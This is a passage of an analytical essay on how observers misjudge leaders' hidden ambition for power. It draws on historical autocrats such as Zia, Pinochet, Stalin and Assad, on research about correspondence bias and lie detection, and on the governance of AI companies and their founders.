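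The argument also depends on the founder being better than the likely alternatives and staying that way. Outsiders can't confirm this, and a founder who wanted unchecked power would make the same argument. A time limit on unequal voting would help to tell the two kinds of founder apart. The Council of Institutional Investors has long asked companies to end unequal voting within seven years of going public. A founder who needs protection while a long project matures would lose little by accepting a limit of seven years, or even fifteen, while one who never wants to be removable would resist any date. SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic all went public without a time limit. Many other companies do the same, so this counts only slightly against their founders, but accepting a limit would have been good evidence in their favour.

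## Leaders who hid their ambition before they seized power

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg openly asked for control in publicly available documents. Several of the past century's autocrats reached the top without appearing to want much power, and some were promoted because of that impression. Historians often cannot tell whether these autocrats hid their ambition or developed it once they had the chance, but people often cite them as a reason to distrust modest leaders.

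### Two generals who seemed loyal

Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, chose a new army chief in early 1976, after generals had run the country for 13 of the previous 18 years. The retiring chief, Tikka Khan, recommended another man in writing. Bhutto instead picked Zia ul-Haq, the most junior of the eight lieutenant generals in the running, according to Criterion Quarterly. The usual explanation, given in the Los Angeles Times' *Career Soldier Zia Became One of Asia's Canniest Political Leaders*, is that Bhutto liked Zia's apparent lack of political ambition.

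In July 1977, after months of protests over a disputed election, Zia overthrew Bhutto. Zia promised a new election within 90 days but never held it, and he let Bhutto hang in 1979 after a murder trial that many lawyers considered unfair. He ruled until he died in a plane crash in 1988.

According to a blog post, *Why did Bhutto Select Zia as Chief*, Zia once put his hand on a Quran and swore total loyalty to Bhutto. If true, the story shows that Zia wanted Bhutto's favour, as any general hoping for promotion would. Most such stories also date from after the coup, when Zia's flattery had come to look sinister. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn notes that Bhutto's reasons for passing over seven senior generals are still not completely clear.

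Egypt's president, Mohamed Morsi, made a similar choice in August 2012 when he retired the old military leadership and promoted Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the head of military intelligence, to defence minister. Morsi belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the army had long distrusted. His advisers later said that Sisi had cultivated the Brotherhood's leaders and gone out of his way to show his piety, according to a press report quoted in Middle East Forum's *Morsi Could Discredit Muslim Brotherhood Rule*. As the army prepared to intervene, The Irish Times still described Sisi as sympathetic to the Brotherhood in the headline of a profile.

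Morsi had met Sisi often since the spring of 2011. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Playing with Fire* (2014) explains that the ruling military council had assigned Sisi to manage relations with the Brotherhood. Morsi seems to have shown correspondence bias by taking the meetings as a sign of Sisi's personal interest in the movement rather than as part of his job.

Sisi removed Morsi in July 2013, after huge protests, and said the army was answering the people's call. The following month he said that protecting the people's will was a greater honour than ruling Egypt. He won the presidency in 2014, and constitutional amendments in 2019 allowed him to stay in office until 2030. He may have wanted the presidency all along, or begun to want it when crowds started carrying his picture.

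### When did Pinochet decide?

Historians have examined this question most closely for Augusto Pinochet. Chile's socialist president, Salvador Allende, made him army chief in August 1973 on the recommendation of the outgoing chief, Carlos Prats. Less than three weeks later, Pinochet helped lead the coup in which Allende died. On the morning of the coup, Allende reportedly wondered what had become of "poor Pinochet". Allende's daughter told AFP that her father had believed in Pinochet until the end (Inquirer News' *Pinochet and Allende* (2013)).

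In a 1979 book, Pinochet claimed that he had begun planning the coup in 1972 and kept the plan secret for more than a year. Timmermann (2005), in *Golpes tangencial y frontal*, checked this claim against other testimony and found little support for it. Fellow generals remembered Pinochet insisting that a coup would be madness and would start a civil war. He never named anyone who had shared his secret. On 7 September, four days before the coup, he wrote Prats an affectionate letter, although Prats had retired and Pinochet had little to gain by deceiving him. That same day, the plotters were still discussing whether to include Pinochet.

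However, a naval officer kept a note from 20 August that described Pinochet as "decided". Timmermann doubts that Pinochet knew of an actual plot so early, and thinks an admiral told him about one between 4 and 6 September. Around then, Pinochet sent his family to an army school in the Andes, near the Argentine border. Timmermann thinks Pinochet joined fully only on about 8 or 9 September. The journalist Mónica González also puts his decision about 48 hours before the coup. Joan Garcés, who had advised Allende, concluded that Pinochet was an opportunist who joined whichever side looked stronger.

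Pinochet had a reason to exaggerate his deceit. By 1979 he wanted Chileans to believe that he had planned the coup, not that the other commanders had let him join late. A dictator's boast that he fooled everyone is therefore poor evidence that he did.

If Timmermann is right, Pinochet had no plan in August for Allende's government to uncover. The government wrongly assumed that an officer who opposed a coup while it looked reckless would still oppose it when the navy and air force were ready to act. People who wanted a coup made the same mistake. Pinochet's cousin Mónica Madariaga, who later served in his government, recalled lawyers complaining that they would not succeed while he commanded the army.

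Pinochet's ambition clearly grew after the coup. The four commanders who took power had planned to take turns leading the junta, but by the end of 1974 he had made himself president. He left office in 1990, after losing a referendum, and stayed on as head of the army for another eight years.

### A party secretary and a chosen successor

Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922. The post let him decide who got thousands of other jobs, though it looked like office work. According to Reason's *Inside Stalin's Head*, his rival Leon Trotsky described him as an ignorant and mediocre bureaucrat, and many biographers accepted that description, but the historian Stephen Kotkin rejects it.

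At least one colleague, Lenin, saw the danger. In *Lenin's Testament*, notes he dictated in December 1922, he warned that Stalin had "unlimited authority concentrated in his hands" and might not always use it cautiously enough. In a postscript a few days later, he proposed removing Stalin as general secretary. The party's Central Committee heard the notes in May 1924, after Lenin's death. By then Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev had allied with Stalin against Trotsky, and the three sidetracked the issue (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Lenin's Succession*). Trotsky had led the Red Army and was a brilliant speaker, so he looked much more like a future dictator than Stalin, who had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936.

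Stalin also offered to resign several times in the 1920s, and his colleagues refused. A leader who expects a refusal risks little by offering to resign, so the offer is weak evidence of modesty.

Historians disagree about how much of this ambition was there from the start. According to the Australian Book Review, Kotkin holds that Stalin's personality was formed by politics, including the strain of holding nearly total power while others could still threaten his position. On this view, his colleagues in 1922 could not have detected the later tyrant because he had not fully become one yet. *Dictators and Autocrats* mentions that some historians suspect Lenin's notes were forged. If they were, the warning came from Stalin's enemies and is weaker evidence of Lenin's foresight.

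It is harder to tell what people saw in Vladimir Putin. President Boris Yeltsin said he chose Putin as his successor for his "soldierly character" (Jamestown Foundation's *Yeltsin Gives Interviews as His New Book Hits the Stands*). Valentin Yumashev, Yeltsin's son-in-law and former chief of staff, says Yeltsin wanted someone who would keep the country on the same course, and denies that Yeltsin's family or friends made the choice (The Moscow Times' *'He Tried to Fire Putin Twice'* (2019)). But the banker Sergei Pugachyov claims that he, Yumashev and Yeltsin's daughter made the choice (Dolgov (2015), in *Fugitive Russian Banker Claims He Orchestrated Putin's Accession to Presidency*). Yumashev also helped Yeltsin write the memoir that gives the standard account. Meduza's *Before Putin* (2020) notes that some details changed between Russian editions of the memoir, and that other witnesses find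 the subject sensitive while Putin is president.

Putin had a reputation for loyalty to his bosses, and he lived up to it when his first decree as acting president protected Yeltsin from prosecution. But loyalty to a patron is weak evidence of how someone will treat elections or courts once the patron has gone.

Yumashev said in 2019 that he was completely sure Putin had expected to serve one term, or two at most. He added that Putin, if asked, would almost certainly say he would leave in 2024 (Interfax 2019). Less than four months later, Putin accepted the amendment that let him run again. Yumashev may still be right about what Putin expected in 1999, but he has an interest in defending his father-in-law's choice of Putin, and he misjudged Putin in 2019 after knowing him for more than 20 years.

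### Castro's denials

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba through a revolution in January 1959, so he needed the support of moderate Cubans rather than of a patron. On a visit to the United States that April, he denied being a communist. Vice President Richard Nixon talked with him at length and guessed that he was naive about communism rather than under communist control. In December 1961 Castro declared himself a Marxist-Leninist and said that if his rebels had announced such beliefs while still in the mountains, they might never have made it down.

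Some historians think Castro had hidden his beliefs for years, while others think American hostility and the need for Soviet protection pushed him towards communism. His speech does not settle the matter, because by 1961 he depended on Moscow and had a reason to claim he had long been a believer. Pinochet similarly had a reason to claim he had long been a plotter. A letter from 1954 is better evidence of concealment, because Castro wrote it to a follower from prison, long before he could benefit from it. He advised smiling at everyone for now, since there would be plenty of time later to crush all the cockroaches.

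Americans concentrated on whether Castro was a communist rather than on whether he would let anyone remove him. There was already public evidence on the second question. By April 1959 he was putting off the elections his movement had promised, and he never held a competitive one.

### How patrons make modesty worthless

A ruler choosing a powerful subordinate has good reason to avoid anyone who seems ambitious. But ambitious people know this, and they can act modest until they have the job.

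Suppose 100 generals are eligible to lead an army, and ten of them would seize power if they could. Sixty of the other 90 seem modest. If only two of the ten ambitious generals seem modest, a ruler who picks a modest-seeming general has a 3% chance of choosing a future usurper (2 out of 62). If all ten learn to act modest, the chance rises to 14% (10 out of 70). Choosing at random from all 100 would then be safer, with a 10% risk, because every general the ruler rejects as too ambitious is harmless.

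When a ruler picks only subordinates who seem modest, observers cannot use modesty to tell them apart, even if nobody is pretending.

Some patrons look for weakness rather than modesty in the people they promote. The political scientist Victor Shih told China Leadership Monitor that the veterans who dominated Chinese politics in the 1980s preferred successors with few connections and were wary of promoting the well-connected children of senior officials too quickly. A lack of allies is harder to fake than humility, but someone promoted for that reason can gain allies through the new job. Zia was the most junior candidate when Bhutto chose him, and soon afterwards he commanded the whole army.

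Patrons also need subordinates who are good at their jobs, but capable subordinates are better at judging when a coup would succeed. According to the political scientist Gehlbach, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built the first formal model of this trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. Gehlbach is extending their work to subordinates who can try to take the ruler's place in a coup.

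*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models citizens who must decide whether to keep a government after it passes a reform that could later help it break the rule of law. Even citizens who firmly oppose authoritarianism may support the government long enough for democracy to weaken, because they are unsure what it intends. A survey experiment in Poland supported the model.

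The problem is smaller with founders such as Musk, Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, because nobody chose them for seeming harmless. It would matter more if a founder chose a successor, or if a board replaced a chief executive it considered too domineering.

### Ambitions announced in advance

Adolf Hitler hid much less than most of these men. He attacked parliamentary democracy in *Mein Kampf*, and in September 1930 he told a court in Leipzig that his party would win power legally and then reshape the state as it saw fit. Conservative politicians still persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg to make him chancellor in January 1933. They gave the Nazis only three cabinet posts, including Hitler's, and Franz von Papen, the vice-chancellor, reportedly said that within two months they would push Hitler so far into a corner that he would squeak. By July the Nazis had outlawed every other party.

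Papen knew that Hitler wanted power but wrongly thought he could contain him. Others explained away what Hitler said. In 1922 the New York Times reported that well-informed sources thought his antisemitism was less genuine than it sounded and mainly a way to attract followers. Benito Mussolini was just as direct that September, saying that his programme was simple and that the Fascists wanted to govern Italy. The king made Mussolini prime minister the next month, and by 1925 Mussolini was openly building a dictatorship.

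People had some reason to ignore such announcements, because most agitators who make them never get near power. Hitler's party won under 3% of the vote in 1928. The poor result was a reason to doubt that he would succeed, but not that he meant what he said. He also hid some of his plans. In 1933 he gave speeches about peace while preparing to rearm.

### The people missing from the list

It is easy to list autocrats who once looked harmless, but the list cannot show how often observers miss a future autocrat, because whoever compiled it chose the cases for that reason. Even a complete list of usurpers would supply only half of the likelihood ratio, because it would leave out everyone who never seized power. A fair test needs all four of these groups:

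| | Seized power or refused to give it up | Gave power up or never tried to take it |
|---|---|---|
| **Seemed ambitious** | Hitler, Mussolini: good records | Washington, Tantawi: good records only for famous people |
| **Seemed harmless** | Zia, Pinochet: good records, but coloured by hindsight | Prats, Hu Jintao and most other officials: poor records |

George Washington alarmed some Americans mainly because of his position. In 1777 John Adams complained that members of Congress venerated Washington too much. In 1782 one of Washington's officers suggested that he become king, and Washington angrily refused. He gave up command of the army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms. Historians remember this because he was already famous, and they have much less to say about obscure generals who could have marched on the capital but chose not to.

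Field Marshal Hussein Tantawi led the council that ruled Egypt for 16 months after the 2011 revolution. The army seemed reluctant to hand over power until President Morsi retired Tantawi (Dawn's *Egypt army chief turns on the president who promoted him*). Tantawi did not resist, perhaps because younger commanders wanted his generation's jobs and would not have backed him.

Many other people who looked ambitious lost their posts before they could act. If a ruler dismisses a general he suspects of planning a coup, the general may be remembered only as a retired officer, whether or not he was planning one. Historians therefore cannot tell how many of these suspicions were correct.

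Modest subordinates who stayed modest are by far the largest group and the least studied. Before the coup in Chile, Prats argued at meetings of generals that the army should stay out of politics. Six generals supported him, including Guillermo Pickering, Mario Sepúlveda and Pinochet, according to Timmermann. Prats, Pickering and Sepúlveda left the army before the coup, and only Pinochet became a dictator. In China, party elders chose Hu Jintao, an engineer known for caution, a decade before he became leader in 2002. He gave up leadership of the party and the military in 2012 and the presidency in March 2013.

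It would be better to study everyone who held a particular job, including those who never seized power. Pakistan created the post of chief of army staff in 1972, and two of the first 11 generals to hold it, Zia and Pervez Musharraf, staged coups. Both reportedly got the job partly because they seemed unthreatening. Tikka Khan, whose role in the 1971 war had earned him the name "Butcher of Bengal", served Bhutto for four years, retired on schedule and later joined Bhutto's party. To find out whether appearances predicted coups, a researcher would need records of how all 11 seemed when they were appointed, written before anyone knew what they would do.

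## Character or circumstances: explaining the same conduct two ways

Zia ul-Haq and Pervez Musharraf both seized power while leading Pakistan's army. They may have been unusually ambitious, or they may have faced situations that would have tempted most generals. Musharraf's coup in October 1999, for example, began within hours of the prime minister dismissing him. Almost anything a leader does to gain or keep control allows the same two explanations, and observers tend to settle on character too quickly.

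### Essays about Castro

*The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) is the best-known demonstration of this tendency, called correspondence bias. Jones and Harris gave 51 Duke University students a short essay about Castro's Cuba, presented as another student's answer in a politics exam. Some participants saw an exam question that let the writer choose a side, while others saw one that told him which side to take. Everyone then estimated the writer's real opinion of Castro on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly in favour).

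When the examiner chose the side, readers should have learned almost nothing from it. A student who hated Castro and one who admired him would both have written what the question demanded, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Yet readers rated the student who had to defend Castro 21 points higher than the one who had to attack him. Knowing about the assignment halved the gap but did not close it:

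| Experiment | Who chose the side | Rating after an essay in favour | Rating after an essay against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke, first experiment | The writer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| | Someone else | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Duke, second experiment | The writer | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| | Someone else | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |
| Philippines, 2017 | The writer | 54.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 |
| | Someone else | 52.8 | 31.5 | 21.3 |

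Jones and Harris were surprised, and wondered whether some students had missed the instructions. In the second experiment, with 97 students, a debate speech replaced the essay, and the team's adviser had picked the side. Participants understood that the debater had hardly any choice but still made the same mistake. So did those who had just written an assigned speech themselves.

The mistake might have been partly reasonable, since someone who can produce good arguments for Castro may have some sympathy for him. For a third experiment, Jones and Harris therefore recorded speeches about racial segregation and played them to 125 men, who also heard the experimenter offer the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. The side the speaker took still strongly affected what listeners thought he believed.

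One of psychology's more reliable findings is that people tend to take an essay as the writer's own view even when they know the position was assigned. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) tested this on 7,197 people, using assigned essays about the death penalty. On a 15-point scale, participants estimated the writers' own support for the death penalty at 10.98 if they had to defend it and 4.45 if they had to oppose it. The gap was wider among participants who found the essay persuasive, so an executive who argues well for a position the job requires may seem to believe it. *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes* (Nalipay, 2017) copied the first Duke experiment more closely, with 145 Filipino students and essays about a disputed reproductive health law. Knowing that the essay was assigned made no difference to the views these students attributed to the writer.

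The size of the bias may vary between cultures. An earlier study of assigned essays found a gap of 7.5 points among American students but only about 2 among Japanese students. Klein and colleagues concluded that location mattered little for the effects they tested, but Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues question whether the project could test this properly in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*.

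### Three questions and a substitution

Also in 1967, the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed three questions for deciding whether a person or a situation explains an act:

- **Consensus:** do other people act the same way in that situation?
- **Distinctiveness:** does this person act differently in other situations?
- **Consistency:** does this person act the same way each time the situation recurs?

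Suppose a chief executive insists on approving every new model before release. If most chief executives in the industry do the same, and this one delegates other big decisions, the job probably explains the insistence. If few others do it, and this one also insisted on approving everything at two previous companies, character is the better explanation. If the executive insisted only once, temporary circumstances may explain it.

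The questions suggest a substitution test, in which the observer imagines a typical person who might plausibly have held the leader's post, with the same information, rivals and risks. If that person would probably have done the same thing, the act reveals little about the leader. This is mostly Kelley's consensus question, and it gives a rough idea of the half of the likelihood ratio that observers forget. The other two questions help show whether any remaining difference is a lasting trait.

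The imaginary replacement should inherit only circumstances the leader did not create. A ruler may cling to office because he fears prison, but that fear does not excuse him if he would be imprisoned for murdering his opponents. Observers can also make the opposite mistake to correspondence bias, since a leader's admirers can always find some pressure that explains what he did. The test therefore needs evidence of what other people did under similar pressure.

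### How an unambitious leader might gather power

Competition gives AI companies ordinary reasons to centralise decisions. A small group can decide faster and keep secrets better, and someone has to divide scarce computing power between research teams. In April 2023, less than five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Google merged its two main AI laboratories under Demis Hassabis and said this would speed up its work. Hassabis gained a great deal of influence, but Google would have had reason to merge the laboratories whoever was in charge. Competition is a weaker excuse for founders who chose to enter the race after warning that it was dangerous.

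Founders also have reason to fear losing the top job, since many of the founders Noam Wasserman studied lost it. A founder who has watched this happen to friends may demand protection without wanting power over anyone outside the company.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death or a constitutional process. Among the 303 whose fate was clear, regime insiders removed 205, or 68%, and popular uprisings removed 32. Because the figures leave out dictators who died in office or handed over power by the rules, they do not mean that insiders remove two-thirds of all dictators. But they suggest that a dictator should worry more about the generals and officials around him than about a popular uprising.

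In Svolik's account, dictators and their allies find it hard to trust each other because no independent court can enforce a deal between them and either side may use violence. The allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow the ruler, which gives him a reason to get rid of anyone who could carry it out. If he takes a little power from them, they may hesitate to act because they could die if a coup failed. Each success makes him harder to remove. Most dictators never escape the threat from their allies, but a few, such as Stalin, become too strong for anyone around them to challenge.

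Losing power can be fatal, as it was for Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, whom soldiers shot after a summary trial in December 1989. A dictator who wanted only to stay alive would therefore have reason to dismiss popular generals. However, Svolik's theory does not show that fear is dictators' main motive, because it also assumes that they want more power at their allies' expense. According to the theory, two equally ambitious rulers can end up with very different amounts of power because one had better opportunities.

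### Does power change people?

A leader who first gathered power out of fear or necessity might come to like it. Psychologists have studied whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 173 working adults and an experiment with 102 students. The researchers measured each person's moral identity, meaning how important being fair, generous and caring was to that person's sense of self. In the experiment, some students wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each student then took between zero and ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

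Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. The survey found a similar pattern. On this evidence, power can make people more or less selfish, depending on their moral identity.

The writing exercise is a weak point. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) argue in *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the field, that participants who have just written about power can guess what the experiment is about and may behave as they think powerful people should. Other findings that relied on the exercise have not held up well. A 2006 experiment with 42 students found that remembering having power made people worse at seeing another person's point of view, by 0.77 standard deviations. When Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated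 it with 2,969 people in *Many Labs 3*, the difference was only 0.03.

In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated another experiment from the same research and also found no clear effect. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), who included one of the original researchers, replied that the exercise's effect depends on how easily people can remember having power. None of these replications measured selfishness or moral identity, so they do not refute DeCelles and colleagues, but they make it risky to rely on one experiment with 102 students.

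Sturm and Antonakis prefer experiments that give participants real power over other people's money. In one, which Antonakis helped to run, leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. Among the 478 participants, leaders more often enriched themselves at the group's expense when they had more followers and more freedom to choose the payouts. In a second study, 240 people made repeated decisions. The more honest ones behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues also found, in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, that leaders with more payout options behaved more selfishly.

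These results suggest that power can change how people behave as well as reveal what they are like. But power also gives leaders more chances to act selfishly, so some of the effect may be temptation. In another experiment that Sturm and Antonakis describe, powerful people made fewer self-serving decisions when they had to account for how they made them. All these experiments involved small sums and short periods, so they are a poor guide to how twenty years in office would affect a president.

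### OpenAI's founders in 2017

The four founders who argued over control of OpenAI in 2017 all faced the same race with Google and the same need for billions of dollars. The race may explain why they wanted a for-profit company, but it cannot explain why they wanted different things from it. Their positions also differed, however, because Elon Musk was rich and the others needed his money. The substitution test therefore has to compare each founder with a typical person in that founder's position:

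| Conduct | Would a typical person in that position have done it? |
|---|---|
| Musk asked for a majority of the shares | Probably, since he expected to be the main source of money |
| Musk refused to sign a limit on how long he would keep control, by Sam Altman's account | Probably not, if he really meant to give it up |
| Altman wanted to be chief executive | Probably, since many founders of start-ups want the job |
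| Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever rejected control by one person | Probably, since they would have lost influence over their own work |

By this test, most of what the founders did was ordinary, and only Musk's reported refusal to sign a limit stands out.

The answers to Kelley's other two questions count somewhat against a purely situational explanation of Musk's conduct. He has sought strong voting power at SpaceX and Tesla as well as OpenAI, and has kept doing so for years. This suggests a lasting preference for control over companies he runs. But in all three cases he was a leader with great bargaining power who had once lost a chief executive's job, and similar circumstances can produce similar conduct. His behaviour at an organisation that mattered to him but where he could not hope to be in charge would be more informative.

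The test can't be taken much further in Altman's case because too little is known about his reasons. His co-founders said his explanations for wanting the CEO title kept changing. This could mean that he was hiding a wish for power, or only that he found it awkward to say he thought he would do the job better than they would.

### An eye doctor in charge of Syria

Bashar al-Assad, whose early career Svolik describes, is useful for this test because he did not compete for power as a young man. He trained as an eye doctor and was living in London when his older brother, the intended heir, died in a car accident in 1994. Their father, President Hafez al-Assad, called Bashar home, sent him to a military academy and spent his own last years removing people who might challenge Bashar. Bashar became president in July 2000, at 34.

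In his first months in power, Bashar freed hundreds of political prisoners and tolerated political discussion groups, but in 2001 the security services began arresting the organisers. Some observers blamed powerful officials left over from his father's time. If these officials had been the main obstacle to reform, repression should have eased once they were gone. Several of the most prominent had left by 2005, but the arrests continued. This counts against that explanation, though Bashar still had the general reason Svolik gives for a ruler to fear the people around him.

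Mass protests reached Syria in March 2011. Other Arab rulers who faced protests that year offer a rough answer to Kelley's consensus question. Tunisia's president fled after four weeks and Egypt's Hosni Mubarak resigned after 18 days, both once their armies would no longer protect them. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi fought until rebels captured and killed him. Most of Assad's army stayed loyal, partly because many senior officers belonged to his Alawite religious minority and feared what would happen to them if he fell. By August, Mubarak was on trial in Cairo, so Assad could also see that he might be prosecuted if he resigned.

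A typical dictator with a loyal army might well have stayed and fought, but is much less likely to have done everything that investigators say Assad's government did. An investigation by the United Nations and the international chemical weapons watchdog concluded that his government was responsible for the 2017 sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Assad called the attack a fabrication. Few rulers fighting for survival have used nerve gas on their own people, so fear of losing office explains his refusal to resign much better than it explains such an attack.

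Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and he fled to Russia. A statement published in his name that month said he had never sought office for personal gain. This may have been true in 1994, when he was still in London. An observer looking for signs of ambition for power in his life up to then would have found hardly any and badly underestimated how dangerous he could become.

### The people who get the job

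Assad inherited his post, but most leaders had to compete for theirs, which makes it harder to separate character from circumstances. Suppose that one in ten junior candidates is determined to gain power, and that each of them is twice as likely as anyone else to win each of three promotions. After the third promotion, the determined candidates will hold 47% of the top jobs:

(0.1 × 2³) ÷ (0.1 × 2³ + 0.9) = 47%

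A situation that rewards people for seeking power will fill up with people who seek it, which is a serious problem for the substitution test. If most heads of AI companies would have demanded the same control, we can't tell from the demand which of them is unusually ambitious, but they might all be more ambitious than the people who never got that far. Comparing them with the general public would avoid this problem but create another, because most people have never had to protect a company from its investors.

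Sturm and Antonakis point out the same difficulty in studies of real leaders. If powerful people are more corrupt than others, power may have corrupted them, or corrupt people may have been more eager to get it. Experiments solve this by assigning power at random, but heads of state and AI company leaders don't get their power that way.

The cause of a leader's conduct affects what might prevent it. If a ruler clings to office because he fears prison, a credible promise of safety might persuade him to leave, while a ruler who enjoys power would probably refuse. If a race between companies is driving their leaders to centralise control, replacing one leader may achieve little. But the danger does not depend on the motive. A chief executive who takes away the board's power to dismiss him because he fears a hostile takeover will be just as hard to remove as one who does it because he loves being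 in charge.

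## How leaders manage their image and how far it misleads observers

Many leaders pay for help with the impression they make. People detect lies only slightly better than chance, though observers often believe they would notice a leader's act, especially in person. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

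An observer's impression that a leader is lying is so unreliable that it should barely change the observer's mind. Suppose one in ten leaders who promise to give up power is lying. If an observer with average skill at detecting lies thinks a particular leader is lying, the probability that the leader is lying rises from 10% to about 12%.

### What the lie-detection experiments tested

In a typical experiment, people watched a stranger talk for less than a minute and had to decide immediately whether the stranger was lying, with no chance to check anything. Most participants were students. Others were police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, but they did no better than other people who judged the same statements.

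People who watched silent video of a speaker could tell lies from truths only about 50.5% of the time, little better than guessing, and people who read a transcript did better. Those who talked with the speaker were more trusting than onlookers but no more accurate, so Neville Chamberlain made a common mistake when he took comfort from Hitler's manner. Speakers with a strong incentive to be believed looked less honest on silent video, whether or not they were lying, so an honest chief executive who is afraid of losing the company might look dishonest.

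Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of lying, and most have no link with lying, while most of the others have only a weak one. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) combines earlier studies and finds that people miss lies mainly because there are few good signs to find, rather than because they look for the wrong ones. People were especially likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), so a leader who learns to speak fluently will tend to seem more honest.

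Public figures differ from the speakers in these experiments in ways that could make their lies either easier or harder to detect. Observers can watch a leader for years, and people did slightly better when they had seen the speaker before (56% against 52%). They also know what the leader stands to gain from a lie. But leaders have far more practice, and accuracy stayed within a few points of 50% even for lies with high stakes. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover a lie days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. Checking a leader's claims is therefore a better use of time than studying the leader's face.

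Even a perfect lie detector would show only what a leader believes when tested, which may change later. Yeltsin's former chief of staff believes that Vladimir Putin expected in 1999 to serve two terms at most. If he is right, Putin could have honestly said so that year, even though he is still in power now.

Software has a better chance of detecting lies when it can learn from known ones. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina trained models on what chief executives and finance chiefs told investors, labelling a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to its accounts. The models beat random guessing by only 6% to 16%. Training software to detect lies about power would be much harder, because there is no equivalent of corrected accounts to show which leaders were lying.

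Language models have also had trouble detecting lies. In one set of tests by David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025), they caught 86% of lies but recognized only 20% of true statements, because they judged most statements to be lies. Newer models are far more capable, but neither they nor people can detect a lie from the liar's behavior if it shows no sign of lying. Models could help more by comparing a leader's claims with thousands of pages of company filings, court records and old interviews.

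### What leaders say in private

Observers can look for lies in a leader's face or score the leader's habits of speech, and the habits may be harder to hide than the lies. Researchers can test this when they have records of what a leader said both in public and in private, but they rarely have both.

After invading Iraq in 2003, American forces found thousands of recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings and phone calls. He had wanted a record of what his ministers promised him, and did not expect outsiders to hear the recordings. Researchers compared 58,000 words of this private speech with 330,000 words from his public speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000. They used software to score how hostile he thought others were, how hostile his own approach was, how far he believed he could control events, and how complex his thinking was. They applied these four measures to everything he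 said, and then separately to what he said about the United States, Iran and Israel, which gave 16 comparisons between his private and public speech.

In 13 of the 16, his public and private scores were on the same side of the average for world leaders. In 13, the two scores were also within one standard deviation of each other, although one standard deviation is enough to separate an average leader from a fairly high scorer. The differences were mostly what one would expect from someone arguing a case. In public he spoke in simpler terms and made the United States sound more hostile, and Iraq less hostile, than in private.

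This is fairly good evidence that a ruler's public speeches can reveal his general outlook. It is weaker evidence about the power motive, which was not one of the four scores. A hostility score could not have shown whether he had weapons of mass destruction. His meetings were also not completely private, because he was performing for ministers who had good reason to fear him.

John F. Kennedy also recorded some of his meetings. Marfleet (2000), in *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, scored the verbs in his public and private statements and found that he was belligerent in private at first. The public could not have known this, because Kennedy hid the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba for six days. When he cut short a campaign trip to deal with the crisis, his press secretary told reporters he had a cold.

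Jonathan Renshon's *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009) is more reassuring. He found that Kennedy's public statements were a fair guide to his private beliefs. Both findings could be right, because a president's general beliefs may show in years of speeches even if he conceals what he is currently considering, such as a plan to escape a check on his power.

### Prepared and unprepared remarks

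Comparing a leader's prepared speeches with unscripted answers is much easier, since both are public. In *Bill Clinton's operational code*, Schafer and Crichlow (2000) compared how Clinton's scores in each changed over time and after important political events. They concluded that unscripted remarks are better, particularly for picking up his personal tendencies. Their study is one of a set on these problems, which Schafer (2000) introduced in *Issues in assessing psychological characteristics at a distance*. In another, Brian Dille and Michael Young measured how complex Jimmy Carter's and Clinton's thinking was in each kind of remark. Together, the studies showed that the source and the setting affect a leader's scores, but that the scores can still be used to tell leaders apart.

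Researchers have not settled which source to use. Kesgin and McCormick used only prepared speeches, following a 2006 book that Schafer himself co-edited. Scoring both kinds of text and reporting both results would at least show readers how much the choice matters.

A leader's goals at the time can also change the scores. In 1981 the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored the complexity of statements by ten elected presidents, according to Scientific American's *Your favorite candidate speaks simplistically*. He found that they used simpler language while campaigning, and that their language became more complex almost immediately after the inauguration. This suggests that they had been simplifying on purpose, since a few weeks is too short a time to learn to think in a more complex way.

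### Speechwriters, coaches and AI drafts

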